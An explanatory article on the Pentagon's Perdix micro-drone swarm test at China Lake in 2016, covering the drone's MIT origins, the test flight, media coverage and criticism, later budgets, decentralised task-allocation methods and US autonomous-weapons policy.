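# The Perdix drone swarm test at China Lake, October 2016

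## What was Perdix, and why did the Pentagon build it?

Perdix was a small battery-powered drone that the US Department of Defense developed in the 2010s to fly in groups. In late October 2016, three US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets released 103 of them over China Lake, a Navy test range in California, and the drones divided group tasks among themselves without individual pilots. People still cite the flight mostly for its size. In *‘60 Minutes’ showcases work at China Lake* (2017), an article from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, test engineer Alex Ordway said it was more than three times the scale of any other known swarm launch, from the air or the ground.

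### The office behind it

Perdix belonged to the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which Ash Carter set up inside the Pentagon in 2012, when he was deputy secretary of defense. By 2016 he was secretary, and in *Defense Secretary Ashton Carter Describes FY2017 $582.7 Billion Defense Budget* (Carter, 2016) he described the office's job as finding new roles for equipment that the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and commercial industry already had. He wanted results in the field quickly, without the usual 10 or 15 years of development.

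The founding director of the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) was William Roper, a physicist who had worked on missile defence. In a rare interview for a March 2016 Washington Post article, reprinted by UAS Vision as *Pentagon Office Plans Drone Swarms*, he compared the US military to a champion football team whose opponents have spent years studying its games. Such a team keeps its playbook but adds some trick plays. The better-known Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent about $3 billion a year looking for new inventions. SCO, with six full-time government employees and about 20 contractors, looked for surprising uses of existing technology. But its budget was growing fast, and Defense Secretary Ash Carter wanted $902 million for it in 2017, eighteen times what it had at first.

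The office kept nearly all its work secret, and when it revealed something, it did so for a reason. Roper told the Post that Carter had cleared a few details of the Perdix work for release partly to get the attention of potential adversaries. According to *Dr. William Bruce Roper*, an official biography from Women in Aerospace, SCO also studied which capabilities to reveal before a conflict to create doubt or impose costs on a rival. Most of SCO's figures for Perdix therefore come from people who wanted to impress China and Russia, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

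### Things the military could afford to lose

*The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Roper's retrospective case for cheap aircraft. China and Russia were rising, he recalled, and would be able to match America's most expensive systems with similar ones. "So we needed to have things we could lose," he said. Cheap machines would go ahead of piloted fighters and ships, stay in radio contact with them, and take the risks. An enemy might then have to spend more on stopping a drone than the drone had cost. The enemy also wouldn't know whether a radar blip was a sensor, a weapon or a real fighter, and the safe course would be to prepare for the worst.

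Roper was looking back eight years, and his examples were larger aircraft, such as Avatar, an SCO plan to send pilotless jets into battle with F-35s. A radar operator might not mistake a drone the size of a drinks can for a fighter, but Roper's argument about cost does fit Perdix. The Pentagon made the same argument when it announced the China Lake test in January 2017, presenting it as an early example of small, inexpensive autonomous systems doing work that had once needed large, expensive ones.

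It is hard to say how inexpensive Perdix was. Roper gave the Post a figure of about $20 million for the programme. Motherboard compared this with the price of a single Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, a radar-spoofing drone about ten feet long that costs more than $300,000. The comparison is loose, because it sets the cost of a whole test programme against the price of one unit, and the two aircraft are very different.

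The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) was vague about what Perdix would do in a war. Its *Perdix Fact Sheet*, a handout that went with the January announcement, lists only low-altitude surveillance and "other missions". Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, gave more detail in remarks that Motherboard quoted. He imagined an aircraft approaching an air-defence system and dropping 30 drones that would form a network. *Military Drones*, a report on the test by CBS's 60 Minutes, suggested that the drones might also jam radar or use mobile-phone cameras to search several roads at once for a fleeing terrorist. The Post noted that the specifics were classified.

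### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Most military drones of the period were flown remotely by a pilot on the ground, so a hundred drones needed something like a hundred pilots. A drone light show avoids this problem by having a computer work out a path and timetable for each drone before take-off, which the drone then follows. The drones look coordinated but don't respond to one another, so if one drops out, it leaves a hole in the picture.

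Drones in a swarm exchange information in flight and adjust to one another to carry out a shared task. Roper demonstrated this to CBS with eight Perdix told to fly down a road as a team. Each drone radioed its position and activity to the others, many times a second while they were deciding which would go where. The operator gives the group a "play", such as surveying a field, and the drones work out the details. They cannot swap that play for another, and the Strategic Capabilities Office says this lets an operator predict their behaviour without managing each one.

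SCO often said that the drones shared a "distributed brain". This metaphor can suggest more intelligence than a swarm needs. Peter W. Singer, who writes about robots and war, gave a plainer explanation in Motherboard's *Swarms of Tiny Perdix Drones Could Accompany US Fighter Jets*. One way to build an autonomous system is to put all the intelligence in a single machine, as with a driverless lorry. The other, which he illustrated with ants, is to connect many simple machines so that the network can do what none of them could do alone.

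### The student project

Motherboard's account of the drone's origin is that MIT students invented it for environmental monitoring and that SCO then took notice. This is true as far as it goes, but military money and military hardware were part of the project from the beginning. Tao, in *The 550 mph Firefly*, explains that the students worked through Beaver Works, a joint programme of MIT and its defence research centre, Lincoln Laboratory, which builds flight vehicles for outside customers, notably the Air Force and the Navy. Between 2010 and 2012 their commission was a small expendable drone that could leave a full-sized aircraft at 30,000 feet and fly a one-hour monitoring mission by itself. The preferred launcher was a flare dispenser, the set of slots from which a military aircraft ejects flares to mislead heat-seeking missiles. Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force supported the work,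 according to *Development of an In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV* (2016), the paper in which Tony Tao and his supervisor, R. John Hansman, described the aircraft. The students called it Locust. (The Navy had a separate swarm project named LOCUST, which used drones about a metre long.)

The dispenser determined most of the design. The standard flare cartridge that the students chose measures 7.1 by 2.4 by 1.9 inches (180 by 62 by 49 millimetres), and the folded aircraft had to fit within those dimensions along with a protective case.

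It needed the case because of the ejection. In the master's thesis on the design, Tao (2012) planned for a launch load of 300 G, or 300 times the pull of gravity, at which a 220-gram aircraft presses on its supports as if it weighed 66 kilograms. The host jet would also be cruising at Mach 0.8 between 25,000 and 35,000 feet, or roughly 240 metres per second, which is too fast for the aircraft to open its small folding wings. So the case first falls with a drag streamer that steadies it and slows it to about 40 metres per second.

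Then the case opens and the wings swing out, one set behind the other. The control surfaces are on the rear wing, and Tao and Hansman designed a mechanism that engages them automatically as that wing unfolds. A propeller at the back pushes the aircraft forward, and it then flies itself.

Engineers describe airflow with the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity. This number is in the tens of millions for an airliner's wing, but was between 30,000 and 80,000 for Tao's much smaller wings. In that range, smooth airflow tends to separate from the wing's surface, and the aircraft became harder to control when this happened. Tao designed a series of wing sections to prevent the separation, using shapes the team could manufacture at that scale.

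Tao and Hansman reported ejection-shock, deployment and flight tests that showed the idea was feasible. They designed for a speed of Mach 0.8. According to Motherboard, the students released the aircraft from balloons in their own trials. The first drop from a fighter that SCO lists was in 2014.

### The military version

Lincoln Laboratory took over the design in 2013 and adapted it for SCO. In Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet’s Flare Dispensers* (September 2016), Roper explained what had to change. Flare dispensers are unheated, so the drone had to work at minus 40 degrees, and it had to cope with weather that hobbyists would avoid. No drone on the market could do this. The dispenser also gave SCO a specific problem to solve, when previously it had only a general wish for small, expendable, swarming aircraft.

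Press reports often treat the student aircraft and the military one as the same. The figures below for the MIT prototype come from Tao and Hansman's work, and those for Perdix come from SCO's fact sheet.

| | MIT prototype | Perdix, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 220 g | 290 g |
| Wingspan | 11.8 in (30 cm) | 11.8 in (30 cm) |
| Body length | 6.6 in | 6.5 in |
| Endurance | 45 minutes at 30,000 ft (estimate, with a 10 g payload) | more than 20 minutes |
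| Speed | enough to hold position in a 58-knot wind (design aim) | more than 40 to 60 knots |

Lincoln Laboratory's version clearly resembles the earlier design. It has the same wingspan and almost the same length, but is about a third heavier. The endurance figures are not directly comparable because one is a calculation for thin air at high altitude and the other describes a drone meant to fly low.

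In 20 minutes, a Perdix would cover about 13 nautical miles (25 kilometres) at 40 knots, or about 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) at 60 knots. SCO gives both endurance and speed as minimums, which suggests that the true distance was somewhat longer. But it does not say at what speed the battery lasts 20 minutes, and these figures assume still air and a straight path. Even with a somewhat longer range, a Perdix could not have flown from a base to a distant target, so it needed a faster aircraft, the fighter, to carry it most of the way.

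### Two years of drops and redesigns

In September 2014 the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, California, dropped Perdix from the flare canisters of an F-16 for the first time. The following year the drones went to Alaska for Northern Edge, a large joint exercise. SCO's fact sheet dates this to September 2015, which looks like a mistake, because *Northern Edge 2015, Alaska’s premier joint training exercise wraps up* (Tomasik, 2015) gives the dates as 15 to 26 June.

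The tallies from Alaska also disagree. SCO counts 90 missions over land and sea, including a swarm of 20 drones. The Post had earlier reported 150 tests, 72 of them from fighter jets. Both counts could be right if some missions involved several drones, but neither source explains what it was counting. Carter spoke of a release at Mach 0.9 during the exercise, while Motherboard described a drop at 430 miles per hour, or about Mach 0.6. These may have been different flights, since the Post reported 72 launches from jets.

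For Roper, the important result was that the drones had found one another in the air and formed a swarm. The evidence is his word and a video, reviewed by the Post, in which the drones moved in packs. SCO had probably flown at least one swarm of more than 20 drones before China Lake. CBS described the October attempt, with a hundred drones, as more than three times larger than anything Roper had done before. If the previous largest swarm had been 20, the attempt would have been five times larger, so SCO had presumably flown about 30 together at some point, though its fact sheet does not mention such a flight.

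The engineers kept changing the aircraft between tests. Roper told Defense One that every component had a part number, so in principle anyone could order the pieces and build one. Many were electronics that the smartphone industry had made small and cheap. He conceded that the Pentagon could have developed a better version of each part, but the commercial ones would keep improving without its help. Lincoln Laboratory 3D-printed the outer body, which made it cheaper to alter the shape after a trial. The software could be changed even faster. In Alaska, the team revised it after a run and flew again the next day.

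Sources disagree about how many generations of Perdix existed by late 2016. Defense One reported in September 2016 that the drone had reached its seventh generation. Four months later, the Department of Defense called the drones in the October test sixth-generation, and SCO's fact sheet listed "Gen 7" as still in design. Defense One most likely counted the version that was still being designed. SCO's account is more specific, and describes the sixth generation's improved canister and injection-molded fuselage. The fuselage is significant because molding suits large production runs, whereas 3D printing suits a design that changes every few months. SCO was by then looking for companies that could build 1,000 drones.

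The Air Force would need to know how often Perdix worked before it could adopt the drone. Roper told Defense One that SCO would decide by the end of the next fiscal year whether the programme was ready to hand over, and that a reliability rating would take "a lot of airdrops". By September 2016 Perdix had made about 300 flights from aircraft. Three Super Hornets would add another 103 in the China Lake test.

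## What happened over China Lake, and what did the Pentagon announce?

Before SCO could fly a hundred drones together, it had to find a test range that would accept them. Roper recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Looming Swarm* (2019) that range officials asked him for each drone's flight plan. He had none, because the drones would choose their own routes, so he offered instead to draw a box around the test area and make sure that no drone left it.

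The flight took place at the Navy's China Lake range on 26 October 2016. The best source for the date is the caption to the Navy's video, in USNI News' *Navy Super Hornet Micro-drone Experiment*. Defense Media Network's *F/A-18 Super Hornets Drop Autonomous Drone Swarm* gives the date as 16 October and credits the Pentagon's news release, but the release gives only the month, so the 16 is probably a mistake.

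### From the jets to the ground

Three F/A-18 Super Hornets ejected the drones from their flare dispensers. Popular Science's *The Pentagon's new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* mentions only two jets, but three is much better supported because both the Pentagon and CBS, whose crew was there, gave that number.

The Department of Defense listed the conditions as Mach 0.6, minus 10 degrees Celsius and the large shock of ejection. At that temperature, Mach 0.6 is about 195 metres per second, or 435 miles per hour. CBS said the jets were flying at "almost the speed of sound", which contradicts the department's figure. Its account is less reliable than the department's, because the department operated the aircraft and gave a specific speed.

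A Perdix left the jet cold and had to start its computer while falling, then detect which way up it was. Its software also had to adjust for small differences in the commercial parts, since one drone might weigh slightly more than the next. Roper explained this about eight months after the test, in Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD's Pathfinder to Progressive Projects*. The cold had destroyed some of the early Perdix, and others had never radioed back. At China Lake, he said, more than 90 percent survived deployment. If a drone did not respond within 60 seconds, the team sent it a kill signal, presumably so that it would come down inside the test area.

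The team on the ground counted the drones as they made radio contact. In the 60 Minutes broadcast, a voice, evidently Roper's, calls out "104 in the swarm" and then "104 alive". The Pentagon's figure in the release, the fact sheet and the Navy's caption is 103. This is the stronger figure for the number launched, since SCO could check it against the number of drones loaded into the dispensers. Someone counting aloud in the excitement of the first minute could easily have counted a drone twice.

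Neither number establishes how many drones flew as a swarm. Ninety percent of 103 is about 93, so Roper's survival rate is consistent with about 93 or more. The department wrote that the jets launched 103 drones, which allows for some losses. The Strategic Capabilities Office wrote less precisely of "a swarm of 103" in its fact sheet.

The surviving drones then gathered. CBS's crew saw them first as flashes of sunlight, then as a group that tightened as it descended. People on the ground had told the swarm to patrol a three-square-mile area. According to Popular Science, a human controller set the objectives, and the drones met them by moving through a series of waypoints.

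The department later released a video of this part of the flight. The drones are hard to see beneath the jets, but the video also shows the whole swarm through telemetry, the data the drones sent back by radio. IBTimes's *Department Of Defense Releases Footage Of Swarm of Mini-Drones* describes four tasks, with the drones hovering over a target in the first three and forming a circle in the fourth. A Perdix has fixed wings and must keep moving to stay up, so the drones must have flown around above each target rather than hovered. Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs* describes the shapes as a straight line, a horseshoe and a circle. Both accounts could be right if the targets lay in a line for one task and in a horseshoe for another, but that is a guess.

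Reports also differ on the size of the circle. IBTimes gave its width as 100 metres. In Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*, the drones circle a point from 100 metres away at speeds approaching 70 miles per hour, which would make the circle 200 metres across. The wider circle is somewhat more plausible because the drones wouldn't have to bank as steeply. In a level turn, the tangent of the bank angle equals the speed squared divided by the product of the radius and the acceleration of gravity. At 70 miles per hour (31 metres per second), a radius of 100 metres requires a bank of 45 degrees. A radius of 50 metres requires about 63 degrees, and the wings have to carry more than twice the drone's weight, which would be demanding for a hundred small drones flying close together. But at 45 miles per hour the tighter circle would need a bank of only about 40 degrees,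 so it remains possible.

Roper told Air Force Magazine that the drones did not have the software for the final manoeuvre when his team arrived at the range. The team saw a need for it and programmed it in within hours. He did not identify the manoeuvre, though the circle comes last in the video. During the flight, the team also took drones out of their groups and put them back, to test whether the other drones would detect the changes.

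The drones came down as their batteries ran out. CBS recorded someone comparing the scene to a plague of locusts. A Perdix is designed to land softly, but IBTimes noted that several crashed during the test. The Pentagon did not announce how long the flight lasted. SCO rated the battery at more than 20 minutes, so the flight probably did not last much longer than that.

### Letting the cameras in

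The CBS correspondent David Martin and his producer, Mary Walsh, had persuaded the Department of Defense to let them film the test. When Martin asked Roper on air why he had agreed, Roper admitted that his first response was that it "sounds like a horrible idea". He did not want the test to fail on camera, but he disliked having fear of failure as his only reason to refuse. He also wanted the world to see that the Pentagon was doing new things. That last motive fits SCO's practice of revealing a capability when it hoped to impress a rival.

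CBS nearly abandoned the story because nobody could keep a Perdix in shot. CBS News' *Capturing the swarm* describes an early attempt at Fort Devens, an Army base in Massachusetts, which produced pictures of clouds and a passing bird. The producers then hired Rudy Niedermeyer, who films golf tournaments and is used to following a ball in flight, and gave him a camera that takes 480 frames a second. At China Lake he practised on groups of one to eight drones, and the crew needed almost two days to learn how to film them. Walsh thought a Perdix was harder to follow than a golf ball because it steers itself, and even the technicians couldn't control where it went.

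The footage is good evidence that the drones left the jets, started up and flew in large numbers. The pattern they made is much easier to see in the telemetry.

### The broadcast and the release

CBS aired the report, "The Coming Swarm", on Sunday 8 January 2017, ten and a half weeks after the flight. The segment also covered Sea Hunter, a crewless ship that the Navy was testing, and Marine Corps robots that searched a mock village for a suspect. The Pentagon published its news release, the fact sheet and the video the next day.

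Carter, who had less than two weeks left in office, congratulated SCO and said this kind of innovation would keep the United States a step ahead of its adversaries. Roper called the drones "a collective organism" and said the swarm had no leader and could adapt as drones joined or left. CBS described it as the largest autonomous swarm ever, though the department claimed only that it was "one of the world's largest".

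In the fact sheet, SCO added that it had flown more than 670 Perdix drones. It also explained that the drone is named after a student in Greek myth whose jealous uncle, Daedalus, pushed him from a tower. Athena saved him by turning him into a bird. Like him, the drone has to start flying quickly after it is dropped.

According to the release, Roper also stressed that humans would "always be in the loop" in the Pentagon's future battle network. The phrase leaves open which decisions they would make. At China Lake, people chose the tasks and shut down drones that didn't respond, while the drones decided where each would fly. In the broadcast, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more specifically that only humans would make decisions about life and death. Perdix carried no weapons, so the test did not raise that question directly.

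The department announced a success before SCO had finished studying the results. In January it credited the swarm with collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and self-healing, and said the test had confirmed the reliability of the design. Martin said in the broadcast that SCO still had a lot of data to analyse. Air Force Magazine reported that the team was still analysing it eight months after the flight, partly to check that the autonomy software had worked as intended. By then Roper was "very pleased" with the software and said everything appeared to have gone to plan. His later assessment is stronger evidence than the January announcement, but he gave the magazine few figures to support it.

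### Was it an infomercial?

Tyler Rogoway, a defence journalist, attacked the broadcast the following day in The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon*. He enjoyed the pictures and accepted that the test had taken place, but he objected that Martin hadn't asked what a swarm of fighter-sized drones could do if shoebox-sized ones could do all this, or why no larger ones were flying at China Lake. Rogoway was nearly certain that such aircraft already existed in secret, though he offered no proof. He also wanted to hear from experts who weren't on the Pentagon's payroll, and he worried that CBS might be going easy on officials in exchange for good footage.

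Rogoway thought Martin had also been soft on ethics, though his own position was unusual. He believed that Russia and China would let machines make such decisions if it helped them win, and that the United States would lose much of the benefit of autonomy by keeping a human in the loop. He wanted officials to defend that choice.

AlterNet called the CBS programme a Pentagon mouthpiece and noted that the Pentagon had pointed readers to the broadcast to support its own statements. The criticism is fair, because CBS relied on Roper to explain what the drones were doing, and the Pentagon then cited CBS as having documented the test. The broadcast and the Pentagon's release therefore amount to one source for anything not visible in the footage.

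Martin called the flight "not just a drone stunt" but "a real test for a real program" in the CBS News piece on the filming. That piece came out on the night of the broadcast, so he was not replying to Rogoway. He was right that it was a real test. SCO had worked up to it over two years of smaller flights, and it spent months on the data afterwards. But a real test can also be good publicity, and Rogoway was complaining about the journalism.

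He was partly right about that. Everyone Martin interviewed in the segment served in the military or worked on one of its projects. But Martin did raise the ethics, asking Selva why a machine that was better than people at recognising faces shouldn't make the decision to kill, and whether he knew where all this was headed. Selva said he didn't know. The report then moved on to Sea Hunter without following up, which is the sort of omission that bothered Rogoway.

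### What became of the plans

The Pentagon announced in January that SCO was working with the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), its link to commercial technology companies, to find manufacturers that could mass-produce Perdix. In the fact sheet, SCO said it wanted the 1,000 drones built "this year". The release mentioned batches of up to 1,000 but gave no date. Neither document announced an order, and no DIUx production contract for Perdix is publicly known.

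The published budgets do show money for designing the next version. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists $1.6 million for Perdix Gen 7 in the 2017 fiscal year and $7 million in 2018. It also lists the same two sums as additional requests to meet "emergency warfighting readiness requirements", so the Pentagon was at least describing the work as urgent. In the next year's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), the Office requested another $10.9 million for 2019. The three sums total $19.5 million, about as much as Roper had quoted in 2016 for the programme up to then.

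Gen 7 was to fly for longer and have more processing power, and engineers were to develop a way to send its images back to the aircraft that had launched it. Roper expected to finish the design by the end of summer 2017. The February 2018 budget set a later schedule, with the first flight tests in fiscal 2019 and product development continuing until the end of fiscal 2020, in September 2020. It also assigned the work to federally funded research centres, a category that includes Lincoln Laboratory. That suggests the drone was still some way from factory production.

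The money for the China Lake test probably came from a different budget entry, for an upgraded Miniature Air-Launched Decoy. In 2017 the Office of the Secretary of Defense listed a "large air-dropped micro-UAV swarm demonstration" under that project for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2016. The project had about $26 million that year, but the budget does not list the swarm's cost separately.

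SCO also planned to move Perdix into the services' existing programmes, and Roper's decision on the Air Force was due by about September 2017. In March 2017 he told an audience that he feared the Air Force would be less willing than the other services to adopt swarms, C4ISRNET reported. He was surprised that Perdix had attracted so much attention, and pointed out that its software and lessons could go into later programmes, which would have been a kind of handover even if no service bought the drone.

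By the middle of 2017 the Marine Corps, Air Force, Navy and special operations forces were all interested, but Air Force Magazine reported that the services had not decided what they wanted. SCO was only starting to think about what the drone should carry. Roper no longer sounded keen on buying 100,000 drones at once and leaving them on a shelf for ten years. He preferred small orders with improvements between them.

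In February 2018 the Office of the Secretary of Defense was still asking for money to allow a "smooth transition" of Perdix, but it did not name a receiving service. In the same budget, by contrast, Sea Mob, SCO's group of crewless boats, was due to pass to the Marine Corps and Navy in 2019.

The idea that Perdix might enter service in 2017 came from CBS. CBS News' *Preview* said the drones could be fielded "as early as this year", and Martin said much the same in the broadcast. The Pentagon's release and fact sheet gave no date for operational use. When CBS repeated the report that August, Paramount Press Express' *"60 Minutes" Listings for Sunday, August 20* called the drones "experimental".

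Roper left SCO in February 2018 to run acquisition for the Air Force. A year later he still loved swarms, but he told reporters that the Pentagon had to answer basic questions before swarms could move beyond science and technology. He asked how the Pentagon would test and certify a swarm, and whether the swarming software would belong to each type of aircraft or come from a separate programme that supplied all of them.

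The public record doesn't show whether any service took over Perdix or used it in operations, whether anyone built the 1,000 drones, or whether the programme failed. SCO was so secretive that it could have fielded or abandoned the drone without announcing it.

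## What did the swarm decide for itself, and how much of that was shown?

At China Lake, people decided what the swarm should do. By the Pentagon's account, the drones then decided which of them would do each part and how to fly it. A month before the test, Roper had told Defense One that drones assigned to survey a field would "allocate and optimize the best way to do it", and that the user would communicate only with the swarm as a whole.

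### Plays and kill signals

The user's instruction is called a "play". Missy Cummings, a former Navy F/A-18 pilot who directed Duke University's robotics programme at the time, told Smithsonian magazine that a playbook lets a person tell a team of robots what to do without typing code. Someone still has to write the code beforehand. SCO's engineers wrote the final manoeuvre at the range and the drones flew it without pilots, so any choices the drones made were within a manoeuvre that people had designed.

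The drones couldn't switch plays, and Kelsey Atherton wrote in Popular Science that they appeared to decide only where they flew.

The clearest public example of that decision-making comes from a different flight, in which eight Perdix divided up a road. Roper conceded to 60 Minutes that the drones looked "helter-skelter" while they organized themselves. He said the aim was for them to "converge to a good enough solution" and get on with the job. This flight shows only what eight drones did, and coordinating a hundred is much harder, but a viewer could easily mistake it for part of the 103-drone test.

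People could also end a drone's flight with the kill signal for unresponsive drones. Roper didn't tell Air Force Magazine whether a person sent each signal or a ground computer sent it automatically, how many drones received one, or what it made a drone do. In the CBS broadcast, someone reports "all units killed" after the eight drones have landed, so the team may have used "kill" to mean switching a Perdix off.

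The signal would have worked on a drone that had stopped answering but could still receive. A drone with a dead receiver couldn't have received it and would presumably have flown on until its battery ran out, unless SCO had given it a built-in rule for losing contact.

### Sharing work without a leader

No public source identifies the algorithm Perdix used to divide its work, but engineers had already published such algorithms. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes one, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which they developed in the same MIT department where students designed the original drone. There is no evidence that Perdix used it, so what follows only illustrates this kind of method.

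The method works like an auction without an auctioneer. Each drone calculates a bid for the tasks it could do. It also keeps a list of the best bid it has received for each task and which drone made it. The drones exchange these lists, and a drone gives up a task when it finds a better bid from another drone. Because they all apply the same rule to the same bids, they end up with the same list of winners.

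Suppose drones A, B and C have to search three segments of a road. Each drone bids its distance from the start of a segment, and the closest drone wins that segment.

| Distance in metres | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 200 | 300 | 700 |
| Drone B | 250 | 450 | 600 |
| Drone C | 800 | 500 | 400 |

Each drone starts by bidding its distance to the nearest segment. A bids 200 metres and B bids 250 metres for Segment 1, while C bids 400 metres for Segment 3. When they exchange bids, B drops out of Segment 1 because A is closer. B would lose Segment 3 to C, but no drone has claimed Segment 2, so B bids 450 metres for that. After another exchange there are no conflicts left, and the drones set off.

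The drones will fly 1,050 metres in total to reach their segments. The total would have been 950 metres if A had taken Segment 2 and B had taken Segment 1, but A had no reason to give up a segment it had won. This is the sort of compromise Roper meant by a good enough solution. Choi and his co-authors proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scoring, the drones always reach an assignment without conflicts. They also proved a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best one.

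Now suppose B fails before it reaches Segment 2. A and C stop receiving its broadcasts, and after a set period of silence they delete its bids, which leaves the segment unclaimed. In the bundle version of the algorithm, a drone can queue several tasks and bid the extra distance that a new one would add to its route. If Segment 2 would add 250 metres to A's route and 400 to C's, A takes it and C keeps its existing route.

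A can't tell from B's silence whether B has stopped searching or has only lost its radio. If only the radio has failed, both drones will search Segment 2. If A waits longer before taking over, this duplication is less likely, but a real gap stays open for longer, so the designer has to choose between the two.

The example also leaves out that real drones may disagree slightly about where a segment starts, which makes their bids a little inaccurate. They can still agree on the winner, because they compare bids and don't need identical maps. Their messages also won't arrive in neat rounds. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) builds on a version of the algorithm for drones that send and receive at different times.

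### A hundred radios

Three drones can exchange bids easily. The difficulty grows faster than the swarm does, because the number of pairs among *n* drones is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Eight drones form 28 pairs and 103 form 5,253, so a swarm about 13 times larger has nearly 188 times as many pairs. (If about 93 drones survived the launch, they formed 4,278.)

The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) said that every Perdix communicated with every other. A single update from all 103 drones would have taken 10,506 messages if each drone had messaged the other 102 separately, but only 103 if each had broadcast once to all the others. Broadcasting is the obvious choice, though SCO didn't publish how the radios worked.

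Even with broadcasting, the message traffic adds up. Roper mentioned exchanges "many times a second" without giving a figure. If each drone sent ten updates a second, 103 drones would make 1,030 broadcasts a second. On one shared channel, each broadcast would have less than a millisecond, and every drone would have to process 1,020 incoming messages a second. Cummings said that swarm size had no theoretical limit but that bandwidth limited it in practice, at least for the time being.

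Engineers can reduce the communication load. The algorithm by Choi and colleagues needs only local communication, so a drone can send its list to its neighbours, which pass it on. Drones can also send less often once they have settled their tasks. Perdix may have done this, since Roper was describing the moments when the drones were "first sorting out" who would do what.

Heavy reliance on radio is also a military weakness. In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, an Air Force engineer, warned that a swarm whose members need constant links is at considerable risk of failure when communications degrade. He preferred simple rules modelled on flocking birds: each drone avoids collisions, matches the velocity of those around it and stays near the group, so none has to keep track of all the others. The drones fly less precisely this way, which he thought acceptable.

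The design SCO described sounds like the kind that worried Enloe, though he wasn't writing about Perdix. Atherton presumed that the swarm could keep flying to its preset objectives if it lost contact with its human controller. That seems reasonable, but an enemy might also jam the links between the drones, and then they couldn't exchange bids or learn that one of them had dropped out.

### The evidence for the three behaviours

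The Department of Defense credited the swarm with collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and self-healing. It published no measurements of any of them.

Collective decision-making is the most important of these claims and the hardest to show on film. The telemetry video shows the drones moving together from one objective to the next, but not where the decisions came from. The routes are unlikely to have been planned entirely before take-off, because nobody could have known which drones would survive ejection or exactly where they would start flying. However, a computer on the ground could have assigned the jobs once the drones were in the air, and the video might have looked the same.

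The reason to think the drones did coordinate themselves is Roper's word. He said the real objective at China Lake was to confirm that SCO's software let the drones work as a team without instructions from people, and after months of analysis he considered that done. He was in a position to know, and the eight-drone display fits what he said, but he also ran the programme and so had an interest in its success. Settling the matter would require the messages between the drones, a record of each drone's task at each moment, and everything the ground station sent. The drones' autonomy would be hard to doubt if these data showed that the ground station sent only the play and that the drones divided the work differently when they started from different positions.

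The evidence for formation flying is better, because people could see some of it. CBS filmed the group tightening as it came down, and the telemetry showed the drones in a circle. So the drones could reach a shape and hold it. It is harder to tell whether they did so adaptively, because a hundred drones that each had orders to circle the same point at the same distance would form a circle even without responding to one another's positions.

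CBS asked viewers to imagine the split-second calculations a human would need to keep the drones from crashing into each other. The broadcast gave no measurement of how close the drones came, and drones can also avoid one another by flying at different heights. Precise tracks would show the smallest distance between any two drones and whether neighbours adjusted when a gust or a command moved one out of place.

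Almost all the public information about self-healing comes from Roper's description of how his team took drones out of their groups and put them back. He told Air Force Magazine what the team was looking for, but not how many times it removed drones or how long the swarm took to fill a gap. His remark that everything appeared to work according to plan was about the whole test rather than self-healing in particular.

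It also matters how the team removed the drones. A drone that leaves on command can signal that it is leaving, while one that crashes stops transmitting, like drone B in the example. Crashes are harder to handle and are what a swarm would face in a war. Roper didn't specify which case he had tested. To assess the claim, an outsider would need the time of each removal, the tasks before and after it, and any cases in which the swarm treated a drone as lost while it was still flying.

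### Results that nobody has published

Roper's figure of "upwards of 90 percent" refers only to drones surviving the deployment. No public source reports how many drones dropped out later, whether any collided, or how often the swarm completed its assigned tasks. The completion rate matters most to a buyer. Roper had told Defense One that a drone without a high reliability rating would not be "a good match" if the Air Force needed to find a target quickly on a critical mission.

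There is also no public report of anyone jamming the swarm, shooting at it or otherwise trying to stop it. SCO had good reason to leave this out of a first attempt with a hundred drones. But Perdix was meant for places where an enemy would do all of these things, and nothing published shows how it would have coped.

No source reports that the drones at China Lake identified a person, a vehicle or anything else on the ground, though CBS filmed a Perdix that seemed to have a camera. The drones flew to places that people had given them.

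### What the "distributed brain" left out

The road example illustrates Roper's phrase "one distributed brain", since each drone does some of the calculation and together they produce a plan that none of them worked out alone. The drones don't learn from this, so given the same distances the next day, A, B and C would make the same bids and miss the same 100-metre saving.

Air Force Magazine reported that SCO might build self-teaching software into the seventh generation of Perdix, and Roper wouldn't say what he wanted the drones to learn. Because he discussed this as a future capability, the sixth-generation drones at China Lake probably lacked it.

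The CBS broadcast may have confused viewers about what Perdix could do, because it also showed Marine Corps robots that had learned to recognise the correspondent, David Martin. The robots had processed about 50,000 pictures of him, and they picked him out in an auditorium while controlling where a weapon pointed. A naval officer supervised and would have had to give permission to fire. This was a separate project, and it doesn't show that Perdix could find a target.

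### The rules on autonomous weapons

Pentagon policy also treats choosing a route and choosing a target as separate matters. The policy in force during the test was Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Carter signed in November 2012. It required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive did not apply to unarmed, unmanned platforms, so it did not cover Perdix as SCO flew it.

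Roper promised that humans would always be in the loop, and General Selva said that only humans would make decisions about life and death. Both may have been sincere, but their statements went further than this policy, which does not require a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Three years later, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz, who had been responsible for the directive at the Pentagon, listed the supposed requirement among the myths about American policy.

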